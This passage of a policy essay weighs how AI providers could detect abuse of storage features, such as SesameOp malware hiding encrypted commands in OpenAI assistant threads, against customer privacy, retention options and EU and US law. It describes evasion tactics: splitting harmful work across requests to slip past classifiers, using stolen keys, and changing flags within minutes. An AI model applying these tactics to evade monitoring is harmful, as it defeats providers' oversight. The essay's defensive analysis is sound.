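One objection to this ranking is that metadata can be as sensitive as content. A provider could learn from connection times alone that a small bank's lawyers had worked three weekends in a row, which might suggest a merger. Network addresses could show that a journalist's laptop had spent a week in a particular city. Customers can't hide this metadata by encrypting their data, which is also why activity signals work against attackers.

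The objection is strongest for metadata that customers write themselves. A law firm might name each vector store after a client, and a clinic might label conversations with patients' initials. Reading those names and labels is closer to reading content than to counting requests. SesameOp's vector stores had names derived from infected computers, so reading them would have given a provider a clue. But the provider could have counted the stores and noticed that no model ever used them, all without reading the names.

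Companies also tend to protect metadata less than content. OpenAI lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this choice doesn't apply to system data such as usage statistics. A German hospital could therefore keep its conversations in Europe while records of when they took place went elsewhere.

Monitoring activity signals is still no worse a choice than scanning everyone's files, but a provider should limit how long it keeps the activity figures and who can look up a named customer. To find accounts that create assistants and never run them, the provider needs only a few counts per account. Once it has those counts, it can discard the detailed history of most customers.

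### Public pages and private storage

Owners can reasonably expect less privacy for a page once they publish it. OpenAI already treats private and public content differently in some places. It has separate moderation rules for custom GPTs in its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data for it. The customer has to start the moderation process for a GPT that is private to a person or workspace, for example by reporting it, but OpenAI can also start the process itself if the GPT is public. For ChatGPT Sites, which are web pages that users create with ChatGPT and OpenAI hosts, outside companies may run security and safety classifiers and send OpenAI the results.

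A security classifier for hosted pages is much better suited to detecting the fake outage notices than a classifier for violent or sexual text. The list doesn't describe what the classifiers look for, so it is hard to say whether one would have caught the notices.

Shared links are less clearly public. Someone may send a link to one colleague and assume that nobody else will find it. Anyone with the address can open the page, but some users would be surprised if the provider read every such page closely. A page's actual audience seems a better guide to whether the provider should review it than its sharing setting. The provider can probably wait for a complaint before reviewing a chat that two people have opened, but a chat that receives visitors from paid ads is effectively public.

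The privacy terms that businesses negotiate rarely prevent providers from monitoring this kind of abuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so an attacker who publishes a lure from one of those accounts can't use it to avoid monitoring.

### The scan for child sexual abuse material

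AI companies already scan some content that customers have asked them not to keep. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material even for customers with zero data retention, and it keeps any image it flags. A strong privacy promise can therefore include a narrow exception, provided the company states it openly.

OpenAI could not use the same scan to detect encrypted malware commands, because it depends on several conditions that these commands don't meet.

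A fingerprint of a known image can identify other copies of it, but fingerprinting doesn't work on an attacker's encrypted orders. Good encryption mixes a fresh random value into every message, so the same order looks completely different each time the attacker sends it, and a fingerprint of one message won't match the next.

Classifiers for new images don't solve the problem either, because they rely on illegal material being visible in the picture, where a trained reviewer can confirm it. An encrypted order might look the same as a clinic's encrypted backup, leaving a reviewer no way to tell them apart. If the provider flagged all encrypted text, it would have no evidence to justify the flag to honest customers who appealed.

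Even a decrypted command can be hard to judge, because whether it is harmful depends on who sends it and to which server. "List the files in this folder" is harmless when an administrator sends it to the company's own server, but the same command is part of a crime if a spy sends it to somebody else's. A scanner needs little context to judge an abusive image, because such an image is illegal whoever holds it, with very few exceptions.

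Companies also have an established system for handling the results. US companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) describes working with NCMEC and law enforcement to improve detection and reporting. Companies also share tools, and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a new one for detection. Security companies exchange malware samples, but nobody has a comparable list of malicious threads.

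The precedent does extend to material that is both known and unencrypted. A provider could match uploaded files against lists of known malware, though the campaign on Hugging Face defeated such lists by producing a new version every 15 minutes. After Microsoft's investigation, OpenAI could also have searched for the fixed status flags that SesameOp left in assistant descriptions. Google did something similar with its fingerprints for the attackers' calendars. Such a search is narrow and would affect few honest customers, but someone has to find the malware first, and the attacker can change the flags in a few minutes.

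### OpenAI's privacy options

By default, OpenAI can keep customers' content in its abuse monitoring logs. Some API customers can get different terms with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can also impose stricter terms on an approved customer for a particular model. The terms in each row below have the same exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

| Option | What exists for safety checks afterwards | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
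|---|---|---|
| Modified abuse monitoring | No customer content in OpenAI's logs | No |
| Zero data retention | No customer content in OpenAI's logs, and answers that the main model functions could otherwise store aren't kept | No |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted records in the customer's own storage | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it |
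| Safety retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

Modified abuse monitoring leaves the platform's storage features working normally, but zero data retention overrides any request to store a model's answer. OpenAI can impose the measures in the last two rows, with written notice. It uses safety retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

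OpenAI still stores some data for customers with zero data retention. Files, vector stores, threads, conversations and reusable agents are all ineligible, so a conversation that one of these customers saves stays on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it. This is unavoidable to some extent, since a storage feature has to keep data to be useful. Mistral's *Zero data retention* likewise limits the company's version to requests that don't need to store anything afterwards.

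Modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention both remove customer content from OpenAI's monitoring logs across the API, even for features that store data. OpenAI would therefore still have a customer's saved thread, but the log it uses to enforce its policies would not include the text. OpenAI could presumably still log that somebody saved a message and when, because it promises to exclude only content.

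A spy with a new account is unlikely to benefit from these privacy terms, since OpenAI has to approve the customer first. A stolen key is more worrying, because an intruder who obtained one from an approved hospital would be covered by the hospital's terms, and activity signals might then be OpenAI's only evidence.

When Microsoft has excused an Azure customer from human review, an arrangement it also calls modified abuse monitoring, it may still have software check the customer's prompts. The customer can confirm in the account's technical settings that logging is off. If the software finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

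### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and began introducing it on September 22. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it addresses a gap in the existing checks for customers with zero data retention, which examine each interaction separately and so can miss misuse that becomes visible only across many interactions. An attacker might split a harmful project into several requests that each look like ordinary research.

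*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. If a safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or the system selects it as part of a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

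OpenAI's automated systems can search these records for patterns across related interactions. If the systems identify a risk, OpenAI's staff receive only the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and may send OpenAI some of the content to support an appeal.

The customer's text doesn't reach OpenAI's staff unless the customer sends it, but software that OpenAI wrote still has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rightly distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. The article appeared before OpenAI released technical details, and the implementation guide has since addressed part of its complaint. For instance, if the customer also manages an encryption key, OpenAI's own key isn't enough to decrypt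 a record. For the version that keeps encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's documentation refers customers to an appendix in its technical whitepaper.

Hardware could make such promises easier to check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing, which isolates data in a protected part of a processor, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running there. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Customers have to verify the software again after each update. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the abuse monitoring itself.

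Private Safety Processing doesn't cover stored files and threads. OpenAI lists them as ineligible for private retention, and its usual limits on which features qualify for zero data retention also apply to the other version of the process. Text from a file could still be processed if it were part of a prompt. But the process starts with a prompt and an answer, and SesameOp's account had neither, so even a perfect version would have recorded nothing.

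OpenAI could extend the idea to stored objects by having software inspect them in a protected environment and report only a category. This would reduce the harm to privacy from content scanning, but the software couldn't read text that an attacker had encrypted before uploading, because it wouldn't have the key either.

### What European and American law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that customers provide and ask them to store. Uploaded files and saved notes fit this definition well. Text that a model writes fits less well, because the customer didn't exactly provide it. Offering shared chats and published pages probably also makes a provider subject to the Act's rules for online platforms, which are hosts that spread customers' information to the public. Those rules add duties such as running an internal complaints system.

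Under Article 8 of the Act, an AI company that hosts data has no general obligation to monitor what it stores or look for signs of illegal activity, although authorities can still order monitoring in a specific case. Under Article 7, a host that investigates voluntarily and in good faith doesn't lose its protection from liability merely for doing so. A provider could therefore introduce activity signals without the effort itself making it liable for every attack it missed.

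A host's duties become stronger once it learns of illegal content, and it loses its protection if it doesn't act quickly. It must give people an electronic way to report such content, and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge. Microsoft's message to OpenAI about SesameOp, which included a key, would presumably have met that standard if European law applied. A host must also alert the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An attack on hospital computers might qualify, but password theft on its own would not.

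When a host suspends an account or removes content for breaking its rules, it usually has to give the customer reasons. OpenAI says only that it "may notify" people of its reasons, according to its public description of its moderation, and it accepts appeals by email. Fully explaining a decision based on activity signals would teach attackers which pattern to avoid, but an honest developer can't contest "unusual activity" without knowing what was unusual.

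The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats network security, including stopping the spread of malicious code, as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. This favours counting stored objects over reading them when a count is enough. OpenAI's (2024) data processing terms for business customers already included "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the permitted purposes, so monitoring itself would not have breached those terms.

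US law is similar on searching but stricter on reporting one kind of material. Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it. The statute explicitly doesn't require them to monitor customers or search for such material. In its August announcement, OpenAI accepted that the reporting duty applies to AI companies, but its scanning is partly voluntary because the law doesn't require it to search.

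The Constitution helps explain this arrangement. If Congress ordered companies to search their customers' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and exclude evidence the companies found without a warrant. A law requiring AI companies to scan stored threads for malware commands would face the same problem.

No comparable rule requires a provider to report encrypted commands in a customer's thread. The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider examine what it stores but restricts when it can disclose the contents to others. Exceptions include emergencies and protecting the provider's own rights or property. OpenAI may therefore find it easier to close an account like the one SesameOp used than to share the account's messages with another company.

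### The disagreement over keeping more data

Anthropic has made the strongest case for more monitoring. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, including from organisations that previously had zero data retention. It argues that a classifier may be able to detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers sometimes steal a business's credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

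The argument applies at least as well to storage. No single request from SesameOp would have looked unusual, and the malware deleted its orders after collecting them, so a provider that kept no history would have had very little to compare. By that account, the people who suffered most also weren't OpenAI's customers and had no say in its privacy terms.

OpenAI prefers zero retention, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company says it needs some context over time to detect risks. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about where to keep the evidence than about whether to look for patterns.

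A DeepLearning.AI article argues for less monitoring. It says the strongest privacy protection is a system in which the provider can't access the data at all, and it objects that AI companies can decide for themselves what counts as unsafe. Anthropic's general policy, for example, allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years. The article also notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its new design.

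The best argument in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* is that a judge can demand anything a company stores, just as a hacker can steal it. A provider can promise to restrict its own staff's access, but it must still obey court orders. The article cites the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI, in which a judge ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have discarded, including some that users had deleted. It reports that OpenAI also had to produce 20 million chats in the lawsuit. OpenAI said the preservation order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

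According to DeepLearning.AI, many businesses declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of the retention rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because this would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, and planned to make it broadly available in autumn 2026. In the meantime, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention.

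The court argument has less force for a thread that the customer has already asked the provider to store, because a judge can demand that thread whether or not anybody scans it. The argument has more force against new logs of what customers do, especially if the provider keeps them long enough to catch a slow espionage campaign.

Anthropic's solution would also need changes before it could work for storage abuse, because its system sends alerts directly to the customer. This works well when a thief is using a hospital's key, since the hospital needs to know. But if the attacker opened the account, as seems likely with SesameOp, the alert would go to the attacker.
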